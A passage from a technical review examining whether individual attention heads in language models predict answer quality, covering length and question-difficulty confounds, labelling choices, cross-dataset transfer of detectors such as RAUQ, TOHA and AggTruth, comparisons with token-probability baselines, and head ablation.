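A correlation of 0.2 means that a head statistic accounts for 4% of the variation in quality. Now sort the outputs by that statistic, divide them into groups of 50, and plot each group's average quality against its average statistic. The outputs in a group have similar values of the statistic, so averaging hardly reduces its variation. But averaging does remove most of the variation in quality that the head can't predict. For single-output correlation $r$ and groups of $k$ outputs, the correlation between the averages is

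$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/k}} = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.04 + 0.96/50}} \approx 0.82$$

The head now seems to account for about two-thirds of the variation, but it predicts the quality of any particular output no better than before. If the groups were random, the correlation would stay near 0.2.

*Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the RAUQ paper, describes a "notable correlation" between answer quality and average attention in the selected head. The plot's caption refers to "average response quality", which suggests that each point combines several answers. The paper doesn't give a correlation coefficient with the plot or the number of answers per point, so readers can't use the plot to work out how strong the relationship is for single answers. The paper's attention-only test on single answers from the same dataset did no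 better than chance, although it may have understated the signal.

Comparing only the best and worst answers exaggerates how well a head predicts quality in a similar way. Suppose a head statistic and answer quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.2 across the answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions. The statistic would separate the better half of the answers from the worse half with an AUROC of 0.59, and the ten best from the ten worst with an AUROC of 0.77.

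Such small groups also make selection a problem again. With ten answers on each side, the gap between the two groups' averages for an uninformative head has a standard error of 0.45 standard deviations. The largest gap among 32 such heads, the number in a layer, would typically be about one standard deviation. Heat maps of ten good and ten bad answers can suggest a hypothesis, but some heads will seem to separate the two groups even if none is informative. The larger comparison in the RAUQ work, between answers with AlignScores above 0.9 and below 0.1, is less affected by chance, but it leaves out the answers in between, which a practical detector would also have to judge.

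### How length enters a head statistic

A head's entropy and its divergence from uniform attention can change with text length even when the head behaves the same way. When the number of available tokens, $T$, doubles from 100 to 200, the entropy of a head that spreads its attention evenly over all of them ($\ln T$) rises from 4.6 to 5.3. If a head spreads its attention evenly over only the last eight tokens, its entropy, $H$, stays at $\ln 8$, or 2.1, but its divergence from uniform attention, $\ln T - H$, rises from 2.5 to 3.2. This divergence depends only on length, so a probe that includes it can learn to use length even if length is not a separate input.

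The prompt also counts towards $T$. After a 20-token prompt, the average of $\ln T$ is 0.31 higher over a 30-token answer than over a 10-token answer, but after a 1,000-token prompt it is only 0.01 higher. Answer length therefore matters most for short questions without documents, such as trivia. In tasks with long documents, differences in prompt length are a bigger problem.

Attention weights on single tokens also depend on position. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) point out in *Self-Attention as Transport* that if attention is spread evenly, a token's attention to itself is $1/i$ at position $i$, so it shrinks as the text grows. RAUQ's implementation uses these weights, which are the diagonal entries of the attention matrix.

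RAUQ's formula also adds a length effect, because each token's confidence depends on the previous token's. In the 2025 version, Vazhentsev and colleagues set the balance constant $\alpha$ to 0 for summaries, which removes all token probabilities except the first. Each token's confidence is then the previous token's confidence multiplied by an attention weight, so confidence shrinks with each token. The table shows the uncertainty score when every token has a probability of 0.9 and every attention weight is 0.8.

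| Answer length in tokens | Uncertainty with α = 0.2 | Uncertainty with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 5.57 |

With $\alpha = 0$, the score grows almost in proportion to length, even if nothing about the individual tokens changes. If longer summaries also tend to be worse, the score will look like a good detector of poor summaries. The 2025 version's baselines fit this explanation. On summaries from Llama-3.1 8B, average log-probability had a PRR of −0.311, total log-probability, which penalises longer texts, had 0.129, and RAUQ had 0.375. The 2026 version uses $\alpha = 0.2$ for all base models. In its results for summaries, average log-probability reaches 0.419 and RAUQ 0.428, so RAUQ's lead nearly disappears.

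The newer setting still has a length effect, though a milder one, because the uncertainty score rises over about the first ten tokens and then levels off. On datasets that mix answers of two or three tokens with answers of ten, RAUQ would give the shorter answers lower uncertainty scores even if the model's confidence were the same for every token.

### How length enters quality and its labels

Length can create a false correlation only if it is also related to quality or to the quality label, and it often is. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, used response length, model confidence, question type and case category to predict hallucinations. Together they had an AUROC of 0.858,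 while length alone had 0.843.

Sometimes a detector's score correlates with answer quality only because of how quality was labelled. ROUGE-L, a common automatic score, measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer can score badly. If a detector also treats long answers as uncertain, it will seem to find errors when it has only found long answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that random labelling mistakes pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5, while mistakes that depend on length favour detectors that depend on length in the same way, and so can change which method ranks first.

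Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven ways of labelling correctness, and had people judge 450 answers. Counting tokens or characters did about as well as some established measures when the labels were based on shared wording, but came last when a language model judged the answers. AlignScore showed no dependence on length in their question-answering data, which counts in favour of the question-answering results for RAUQ.

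The choice of label can change a result substantially. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L labels with correctness judged by GPT-4o mini. For Mistral 7B on real search questions, perplexity, a measure based on average log-probability, had an AUROC of 0.852 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the GPT-4o mini labels. Answer format contributed to such gaps. Worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap for most of the methods tested on Llama 3.1 8B, probably because the model then phrased its answers more like the references.

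### What van Dijk's checks leave open

van Dijk tested several simple explanations for the success of the divergence probe, using Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA. The table shows how well each property predicts a correct answer by itself. A value below 0.5 means that the property predicts errors, so an AUROC of 0.36 is as informative as 0.64.

| Property | AUROC | AUROC in the better direction |
|---|---|---|
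| Answer length | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Raw output length | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Prompt length | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Ends with punctuation | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Number of digits | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Answer length, labels shuffled | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Longer answers were more often wrong, and length alone predicts errors better than a weak head would. Length doesn't explain the whole result, because the probe's AUROC on this dataset is at least 0.835. The labels probably didn't cause the link between length and errors, because van Dijk counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere in its text, which favours longer answers if anything.

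The table does not show how much the probe adds once length is known. To find out, van Dijk would have to compare a predictor based on length with one that also uses the heads, or compute the probe's AUROC among answers of similar length.

The shuffled labels have a narrower use than van Dijk suggests. They are meant to show that the method doesn't benefit from leaked correct labels, but the only reported result is for answer length, and any single fixed property will score about 0.5 on shuffled labels regardless. The probe needs this check because it combines hundreds of heads and can overfit.

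van Dijk also ran the checks on only one model, one dataset and one random seed. On TriviaQA, answers could have at most 32 tokens. On GSM8K, where they could have 256, length has much more room to vary. On TruthfulQA the model gives only a letter, so answer length hardly matters, but the number of options varies between questions. More options make the prompt longer and the right answer harder to guess. The probe could pick this up through $\ln T$, and no published check rules that out.

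### What remains after controlling for length

The simplest correction is the partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of length from both the head statistic and quality. For head statistic $x$, quality $y$ and length $z$,

$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\, r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose the head correlates with quality at 0.3 and with length at −0.6, and quality correlates with length at −0.5. The numerator of the partial correlation between the head and quality, controlling for length, is 0.3 − (−0.6)(−0.5) = 0, so adding the head to a linear prediction of quality from length doesn't improve it.

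*The First Token Knows* (2026) uses the same formula to test whether a confidence score still correlates with length among equally correct answers. For Llama, the correlation shrinks from −0.16 to −0.02 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on TriviaQA. So even a score that uses no attention weights can still depend somewhat on length.

Partial correlation can miss curved relationships, so Dahlem and colleagues also sorted answers into groups of similar length, each with at least 25 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. Within each group, they removed any remaining linear effect of length from the score and computed the AUROC. They then averaged the AUROCs, giving more weight to groups with more pairs. Length itself scores about 0.5 under this procedure.

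Before the correction, length alone had an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval (a general hallucination benchmark), 0.74 on MedHallu (its medical counterpart) and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. Length had inflated the AUROC of some detectors by up to 0.28. The inflation was 0.13 for a measure of how well attention connects the different parts of a text, in one small model on HaluEval, and close to zero for the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

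After the correction, some attention-based measures still predicted hallucinations, and the better ones reached 0.62 to 0.84. On HaluEval, the signal persisted in five newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, all methods were near chance, at 0.50 to 0.57. Average attention entropy barely distinguished hallucinated from correct answers on HaluEval, differing by only 0.04 standard deviations.

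These figures are somewhat inflated. Dahlem and colleagues reported the score for whichever direction worked better, so no score could fall below 0.5. On HaluEval, almost none of the short answers were hallucinated and almost all of the long ones were, so a fair comparison is possible mainly at middle lengths. The models also read answers supplied by the benchmarks instead of writing their own, and the measures combined many heads. The study therefore shows that attention can carry information beyond length, but not that a single head does.

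With enough data, researchers can also report results separately for each range of lengths. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a detector called the Latent Critic, whose AUROC stays between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four length quartiles. It drops to 0.865 for the longest tenth of answers, but that estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 31 answers.

Position can confound results for single tokens, as length can for whole outputs. Wang and colleagues paired each hallucinated word with a correct word at a similar position in the generated text. When they also removed the normal effect of position on each head, their measures of how consistently heads react changed by only about 0.03.

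### Easy questions and good answers

Question difficulty can produce a strong correlation even when a head's activity doesn't differ between good and bad answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question four times each.

| Answer | Easy: head statistic | Easy: quality | Hard: head statistic | Hard: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
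| 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The pooled correlation, across all eight answers, is 0.89. The within-question correlation is zero for both questions, because a higher head statistic goes with a better answer as often as with a worse one. The pooled correlation therefore comes entirely from the difference between the easy question and the other one.

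Such a head could still help an operator decide which questions to pass to a person or a stronger model. But the operator could not use it to choose the best of several answers to the same question, and calling it a measure of answer quality would be misleading. A statistic computed from the question alone might serve the same purpose. Van Dijk's probe had an AUROC of 0.77 using only attention over the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer.

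Both van Dijk and the RAUQ team assessed one answer per question, so their correlations are pooled across questions and can't separate question difficulty from answer quality. Wang and colleagues came closer to a within-question test in one experiment. They fed their image models both "Yes" and "No" as answers to each of 9,000 questions about what a picture contains, so every question appeared with a right and a wrong answer. A probe on all the heads distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.904 in every setting. However, the researchers supplied these answers, and a head that responds to a wrong answer forced on the model may not respond to a mistake the model makes itself.

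### A protocol for testing one head

A sound study of a single head could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the head statistic and the quality measure before looking at any results. Use human ratings, or an automatic judge that agrees with them for both short and long answers.
2. Generate several answers per question. Put some questions in a selection set and the rest in a test set, so that no question appears in both. About 1,000 questions for selection should make a head with a correlation of 0.2 stand out among 1,024.
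3. Choose one head on the selection set, along with the direction of its relationship to quality. Repeat the whole search with shuffled labels to see how good the best head looks by chance.
4. Evaluate that head once on the test set, using every answer and no group averages. About 200 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and about 800 are necessary for 0.1. Because answers to the same question are related, calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole questions.
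5. Fit one predictor with prompt length, answer length and token probability, and another that also includes the head. Report how much the head adds on the test set, both overall and among answers of similar length.
6. Report the pooled and within-question correlations separately.

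## Whether the same heads work elsewhere and beat simpler signals

A head that predicts quality on one dataset is useful only if it works on other tasks too, or if a replacement is easy to find. It must also provide information that token probability doesn't, because anyone who can read a model's attention weights can read its token probabilities. Published results on both points seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from differences in how researchers select heads, which models they test and how they label answers.

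### Stable under one rule, unstable under another

RAUQ picks the head with the highest previous-token weight in each layer, separately for every answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues recorded how often it picked each head of Llama-3.1 8B on a translation dataset and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. A single head won more than 90% of the time in 8 of the 13 layers for translation and in 5 of the 13 for CoQA. In 11 layers, the most frequent winner was the same head on both datasets. Five of the layers show the range:

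| Layer | Most frequent head, translation | Most frequent head, CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Head 12 (100%) | Head 12 (100%) |
| 16 | Head 30 (99.7%) | Head 30 (91.3%) |
| 22 | Head 9 (99.3%) | Head 9 (64.2%) |
| 10 | Head 10 (87.5%) | Head 0 (95.2%) |
| 14 | Head 19 (84.2%) | Head 16 (27.0%) |

This agreement is impressive, but it is little evidence that the heads track quality, because the selection rule doesn't use quality labels. A head that gives the previous token a lot of weight in almost any text will be selected on recipes, contracts and trivia, whether or not its weight differs between good and bad answers. The predictions were much less stable than the selection. Without token probability, the selected heads did well on MMLU but worse than chance on three other datasets, though the scoring formula may be partly responsible.

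TOHA's evidence is more relevant because TOHA ranks heads by how well they separate hallucinated from grounded answers. Three or four heads per model did this on several datasets, so they are stable as predictors. Bazarova and colleagues also selected heads in Mistral 7B on one dataset and tested them on another. On the news summary datasets XSum and CNN/DM, they found no significant difference in performance between heads selected elsewhere and heads selected on the dataset itself.

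That test could easily have missed a real drop in AUROC. On CNN/DM, TOHA's AUROC was 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.09 over five runs. If the transferred heads varied as much, only a drop of about 0.13, to below chance, would have been statistically significant. On XSum, where the runs varied less, a drop of about 0.07 would have been enough.

Whether the same heads work across datasets also depends on the statistic used to rank them. When Bazarova and colleagues ranked heads by attention entropy instead of the graph score, the best heads on MS MARCO, a set of longer answers, did not separate good from bad answers on CoQA. In all of their datasets, the model works from a text in the prompt, so a head that copies from the prompt does much the same thing in each.

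van Dijk reports the opposite result. The sparse probe on divergence from uniform attention selected no head on all four datasets. The most widely shared head, in the last layer of Mistral 7B, appeared for three of them. No head appeared for all three models either, but this second finding means little. The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, so their order is arbitrary, and head 5 in one model has no particular relationship to head 5 in a model that a different company trained from scratch.

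The lack of overlap between datasets is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a sparse probe tends to keep one of several similar heads and drop the rest. Suppose a model has 30 groups of five interchangeable heads, all equally informative on every dataset. If the probe picks one head per group at random for each dataset, the chance that it picks the same head from a given group all four times is $(1/5)^3$, or 1 in 125. Across 30 groups, the expected number of heads common to all four datasets is 0.24, and the most likely number is zero, even though every head is informative on all of them.

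Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, built hallucination detectors from the attention that each head gives to a source passage. They found the heads so strongly correlated with each other that they gave up on using those correlations to choose among them.

However, random choice among similar heads doesn't fully explain which heads are selected. Van Dijk's probe selected some heads in nine or ten of ten repeated runs on a single dataset. For school mathematics, the runs appear to reuse the same 1,319 questions, so some agreement is inevitable. But for TruthfulQA, each run drew 272 of the 817 questions, and a few heads were still selected every time. Those heads probably have a real advantage on that dataset. The advantage may well disappear on other datasets, since picking a letter, recalling a fact and doing arithmetic are different tasks.

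A direct comparison would involve computing one statistic for every head, measuring each head's AUROC on every dataset, and checking whether the full rankings agree. Bazarova and colleagues come closest by plotting each head's separation on one dataset against its separation on another.

### Whether errors go with diffuse or concentrated attention

Even a stable head is hard to use if we don't know whether wrong answers raise or lower its statistic. Ostmeier and colleagues, whose HeadEntropy method averages the trace of the softmax Jacobian, report that wrong answers have more diffuse attention. Van Dijk found that wrong answers more often have extremely concentrated attention. The measure, the tokens covered, or the use of averages in one study and extremes in the other could explain the difference.

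Ostmeier and colleagues use a measure based on squared attention weights, so the largest weight dominates it. Van Dijk uses Shannon entropy, which is more sensitive to many small weights. The two measures can rank the same pair of attention patterns in opposite orders, as this example with 101 tokens shows.

| Attention pattern | Trace | Shannon entropy | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
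| Half on the first token, half spread over the other 100 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 1.62 |
| Spread evenly over five tokens | 0.80 | 1.61 | 3.01 |

If a head changed from the first pattern to the second when the model made a mistake, both the trace and the divergence would rise. Ostmeier and colleagues would interpret the higher trace as more diffuse attention, but van Dijk would interpret the higher divergence as more concentrated attention. The first pattern is realistic, because many heads give much of their weight to an attention sink.

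Text length alone can raise both measures. As a text grows from 30 to 45 tokens, a head that always spreads its attention over the last eight tokens has a higher divergence but the same trace. For a head that spreads its attention over the whole text, the trace rises from 0.967 to 0.978 and the divergence stays at 0. Averaged over both heads, longer texts look more concentrated by divergence and more diffuse by trace. Wrong answers were longer in van Dijk's trivia data, so length could account for some of the concentration there.

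The two studies differ in the tokens they cover. Four of the five models that Ostmeier and colleagues tested write out their reasoning, typically in 150 to 520 tokens, before giving an answer of 6 to 19 tokens. Van Dijk's models have no separate reasoning stage, so their closest match in the HeadEntropy experiments is Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly. On that model, the plain average of the trace is close to guessing, so it shows almost no overall direction that could conflict with Van Dijk's results.

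One answer can have more diffuse attention than another on average but a sharper peak at one word. For example, if a right answer has a divergence of 2.0 at each of its ten tokens, and a wrong answer has 1.6 at nine tokens and 4.0 at a name, the wrong answer has the lower average (1.84) but the higher maximum. Van Dijk's result concerns such peaks, since the gap between right and wrong answers was larger at the 99th percentile than at the 90th.

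Both studies found the averages more informative than the peaks. Van Dijk's probe did worse with each head's most concentrated token than with its average. Ostmeier and colleagues found that the most concentrated token did nearly as well as the average in most cases, but with Qwen3 8B on medical questions it scored 0.73, compared with 0.95 for the average. Both studies used fitted probes, which learn from the labels whether to count a head's concentration for or against an output. The comparisons therefore show which measure is more informative, but not whether more concentrated attention goes with better or worse outputs.

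Neither study computed the other's measure on its own answers, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes. But there is good reason to doubt that the direction is universal. When there is nothing to copy, a copying head may put its weight on the first token, as Bazarova and colleagues saw in hallucinated answers, and its attention then becomes more concentrated. A translation head that fails to locate the matching source word may spread its attention instead. Anyone relying on a single head would need labelled answers to learn its direction, and would have to recheck it for each new kind of task.

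### What a probe loses on a new dataset

Ostmeier and colleagues measured how much worse prediction gets on unfamiliar data. They fitted probes on one dataset, tested them on the same dataset or a different one, and compared both results with a plain average that uses no labels. The table gives mean AUROC. ICR is a score based on how each layer updates the residual stream.

| Signal | Probe, same dataset | Probe, different dataset | Plain average |
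|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of every head | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Hidden states | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Context share of every head | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| ICR | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In a direct comparison on the same models and datasets, the trace probe's score fell by 0.131 when it was moved to a different dataset, while the hidden-state probe's fell by 0.299. (These drops don't exactly match the differences between the columns, because the columns cover slightly different combinations.) Probes on attention weights and hidden states predict equally well on the dataset they were trained on, but what a probe learns from attention weights transfers much better. One plausible reason is that hidden states also encode a question's topic and format, so a probe can pick up patterns that hold only for its training data.

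The plain average of the trace scores within 0.001 of HeadEntropy's own transferred probe. Labels from another dataset therefore gave no benefit on average, though an average over models can hide differences between them. According to the paper's abstract, the plain average matches a transferred *hidden-state* probe, but that probe scores 0.62 in the detailed results.

Changing how the model samples tokens can also affect how well probes work. Ostmeier and colleagues fitted probes to nearly deterministic outputs and then tested them on outputs sampled more randomly. On trivia and multi-document questions, the AUROC stayed about the same or rose. On medical multiple-choice questions, it fell from 0.94 to 0.70 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.74 to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models' accuracy on these questions fell to 12% and 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the outputs probably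 contained no valid option.

Training on a wider range of data doesn't solve the problem. Vazhentsev and colleagues took seven supervised detectors and trained each on every dataset except the one they tested it on. The table gives the mean PRR on ten datasets for Llama-3.1 8B, for three of these detectors and RAUQ, which needs no training. TAD combines attention weights with token probabilities, and Sheeps uses hidden states.

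| Detector | Trained on the test dataset | Trained on the others |
|---|---|---|
| TAD | 0.538 | 0.220 |
| Sheeps | 0.511 | 0.221 |
| Context share of every head | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| RAUQ (no training) | 0.432 | 0.432 |

On unfamiliar data, RAUQ scores far higher than all seven transferred detectors, the best of which reached a PRR of 0.279. But average log-probability, which needs neither training nor attention weights, has a mean PRR of 0.385 on the same ten datasets. Most of RAUQ's advantage over the detectors therefore comes from avoiding training, and a smaller part comes from its heads.

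### Transfer when the model works from a source

Transfer might be easier when every task requires the model to stick to a given text. Matys and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on two sets of questions (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and two sets of news articles to summarise (CNN/DM and XSum). GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts of the output. The simplest version of their method, AggTruth Sum, adds up each head's attention to the source text, averages this sum over windows of eight generated tokens, and feeds the averages from selected heads into a logistic regression.

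They trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on the other three. The table gives the AUROCs. The hidden-state results come from whichever of three layers had the highest average test score. "Validation" means held-out data from the training dataset.

| Trained on | Detector | Validation | Same task, new dataset | Other task, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | AggTruth Sum | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.67, 0.71 |
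| Questions | Context share | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.64, 0.68 |
| Questions | Hidden states | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Summaries | AggTruth Sum | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.72, 0.66 |
| Summaries | Context share | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.52, 0.52 |
| Summaries | Hidden states | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.63 |

Much of the loss occurs even when the task stays the same. The AggTruth detector trained on CNN/DM summaries drops from 0.89 to 0.71 on XSum summaries, and scores slightly above 0.71 on HotpotQA questions. The validation scores may also be too high. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if the data was split by window instead of by whole answer, the training data would have included most of each test case.

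Context share's performance drops to near chance when it is applied to questions instead of summaries, while AggTruth Sum's does not. Matys and colleagues point out that context share counts attention to the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question, which change from task to task. The source passage has a more constant role. Leaving out the start of the prompt should also remove the first-token sink, which can receive a lot of attention for reasons unrelated to the source.

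Matys and colleagues also conclude that choosing heads carefully is essential for the best results. Their detectors still use many heads, though, and with an AUROC of about 0.7, they miss many errors. The experiment supports the claim that attention to the source carries some information about faithfulness across tasks, but it doesn't show that any single head carries that information.

### Token entropy, stated confidence and the model under test

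A head has to beat simpler signals, such as token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. An even simpler signal is verbalised confidence, where the prompt asks the model to state its certainty from 0 to 100. In tests by Ostmeier and colleagues, token entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.646 and verbalised confidence 0.655, compared with 0.736 for the plain average of the trace. The ranking depends heavily on the model.

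| Model | Token entropy | Verbalised confidence | Average trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.580 | 0.708 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.628 | 0.762 | 0.821 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.576 | 0.613 | 0.800 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.723 | 0.543 | 0.536 |

The trace clearly outperforms the other signals on the Qwen3 models, but token entropy is the only one that works well on Llama. ICR scores highest on Gemma, at 0.773, but ranks answers much worse than chance on Qwen3 1.7B, at 0.271.

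Token entropy may do badly on the Qwen3 models because they reason before answering. Once a model has written its conclusion in the reasoning, it can repeat it in the answer with high probability even if the conclusion is wrong.

The same reasoning stage could also give the trace an unfair advantage. Ostmeier and colleagues capped outputs at 768 tokens and removed those that hit the cap from the training data but not the test data. An output that stops mid-reasoning usually has no final answer and counts as wrong. Long texts also tend to have a slightly higher trace, and because AUROC depends only on ranking, a slight difference can be enough to separate cut-off outputs from the others. On the medical questions, the two smaller Qwen3 models reasoned for more than 500 tokens on average, so some outputs must have come close to the cap. The paper's nine baselines don't include length, so it's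 unclear how much of the trace's lead over token entropy would remain after controlling for it.

How RAUQ compares with simpler signals also varies by model. The table gives the mean PRR over twelve datasets. SAR and semantic entropy both generate several answers to the same question and measure how closely the answers agree in meaning.

| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Falcon-3 10B |
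|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.413 | 0.335 | 0.422 | 0.351 |
| Average log-probability | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.385 | 0.326 |
| SAR | 0.285 | 0.309 | 0.338 | 0.275 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.257 | 0.268 |

RAUQ has the highest mean for every model, but on Qwen it leads average log-probability by just 0.004. Mean AUROC over the tasks and all four models is 0.716 for RAUQ and 0.710 for average log-probability. Adding attention weights therefore helps only slightly, although reading them takes almost no compute.

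Repeated sampling is also better on some tasks, which the averages don't show. On CoQA, a sampling method called semantic density beat RAUQ on all four models, scoring 0.380 to RAUQ's 0.265 on Llama. The answers in CoQA are short, so it is easy to tell from several samples whether the model keeps giving the same one. However, sampling increased the running time by more than 400%, compared with less than 1% for RAUQ.

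### Repeated sampling against a few selected heads

TOHA uses no token probabilities, so its results are a cleaner test of attention against sampling. Its main competitor is SelfCheckGPT, which generates additional answers and checks whether they support the original one. In their main comparison, Bazarova and colleagues gave SelfCheckGPT only one additional answer to keep the amount of computation comparable. SelfCheckGPT improved considerably with 20 additional answers, but TOHA still had the higher AUROC in 13 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, and tied in one.

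Most of those wins came from older models. TOHA won eight of ten comparisons across Llama 2 7B and 13B. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, SelfCheckGPT beat TOHA on CoQA (0.95 against 0.84) and XSum (0.75 against 0.65), while TOHA won only on SQuAD (0.87 against 0.78). The model's highest token entropy also beat TOHA in some cases, such as Qwen2.5 7B on CoQA (0.85 against 0.79) and Mistral 7B on XSum (0.71 against 0.66).

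TOHA has a clear advantage over a linear probe when labels are scarce. Bazarova and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 2 13B with the same 100 labelled examples that TOHA uses to select its heads. The probe scored 0.65 on CoQA and 0.78 on SQuAD, while TOHA scored 0.92 and 0.88. On the other three datasets, TOHA led by between 0.01 and 0.08. Choosing a few heads takes less data than fitting hundreds or thousands of weights, so a small set of heads is most useful when there are few labels.

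### Why one baseline scores 0.685 in one paper and 0.5 in another

Several of these papers use the same baseline, the Attention Score from LLM-Check, a 2024 detector. The score is the sum of the logarithms of each token's attention weight on itself. For the toy text "Paris is in France", these weights are 1, 0.2, 0.375 and 0.2, and their logarithms add up to −4.2. The method then combines all the heads in a layer instead of selecting individual ones.

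Ostmeier and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 0.685 for this score, the best of the training-free baselines in their comparison. Vazhentsev and colleagues report 0.538, and Bazarova and colleagues report 0.44 to 0.61. When the results are split by model, this gap no longer looks like a failure to replicate.

| Model | Ostmeier and colleagues | Bazarova and colleagues | Vazhentsev and colleagues |
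|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.50–0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | 0.53–0.54 | 0.52–0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | – | 0.52–0.54 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.74 | – | – |
| Qwen3, three sizes | 0.69–0.77 | – | – |

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that all three teams tested, and all three found the score close to chance on it. The high average comes entirely from the four models that reason before answering. It is still unclear whether the score in those models responds to errors or to the length of their reasoning, and the same is true of the trace.

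Implementation also affects how well the score works. Ostmeier and colleagues compute it at a single layer, four-fifths of the way through the model. The original version includes the prompt tokens, and when Vazhentsev and colleagues left them out, its PRR on science questions rose from −0.142 to 0.124. Though generally weak in their tests, the score beat every other method they tried, including RAUQ, on summaries from two instruction-tuned models. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, its PRR was 0.321, compared with 0.196 for RAUQ.

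Rankings that combine results from different papers are unreliable, even when the names of the model and dataset match. Van Dijk compares the divergence probe with TOHA on HotpotQA with Mistral 7B, and reports 0.78 for the probe and 0.71 for TOHA. Van Dijk took the figures for TOHA and the other baselines, including 0.48 for LLM-Check, from the paper by Bazarova and colleagues rather than measuring them again. The two papers used different versions of Mistral's instruction-tuned model (0.2 and 0.1). Van Dijk also fitted the probe on about 1,600 labelled answers, while Bazarova and colleagues used 100 to choose TOHA's heads. Any of these differences could account for the gap of 0.07.

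## Whether the heads that predict quality also cause it

The detectors described so far read a model's attention weights without changing them, so they can't show whether a head influences the answer. To test this, researchers alter the head while the model runs and measure how the output changes. The result also matters for prediction. If a head helps produce right answers, there is a reason for it to behave differently when the answer is wrong, and that reason may still apply on new tasks. A head that correlates with correctness only through something like answer length is more likely to fail on new tasks.

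### Removing a head

Ablation removes a head's contribution and measures how much worse the model does without it. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on an unrelated text.

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is", and the only serious candidates are "Paris" and "Rome". The model computes a score called a logit for each candidate, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. One head adds 2 to the logit for "Paris", and the rest of the model contributes 1 to the logit for each city. On an average text, the same head adds 0.5 to "Paris". On "The capital of Italy is", it adds 2 to "Rome" instead. The table shows how changing only this head's output affects the model's predictions for the France prompt.

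| Head's output | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Zero | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Taken from the prompt about Italy | 1 | 3 | 0.12 |

The size of the effect depends on the replacement and on the measure. Mean ablation lowers the probability of "Paris" by 0.26, but "Paris" is still the more likely answer, so counting only right and wrong answers would show no effect.

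Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how much these choices matter in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 heads. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of four words, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time. Accuracy that high could hide a considerable loss of confidence, so Huang measured the log-probability of the right word. Huang used half of the 200 sequences to pick the five heads with the largest effects. On the other half, zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which multiplies the probability by about 0.66. For random heads, the average drop was 0.029, a factor of 0.97, and none of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect as the selected five.

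The five heads therefore affect the output, but it is less clear that they do the copying. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to arithmetic questions by about 0.27. In a larger rerun, random sets of heads often showed as big a difference between the two tasks as the chosen heads did. Zero ablation may explain part of the general damage. As Huang notes, no heads were zeroed during training, so later layers may go wrong because their input is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks information.

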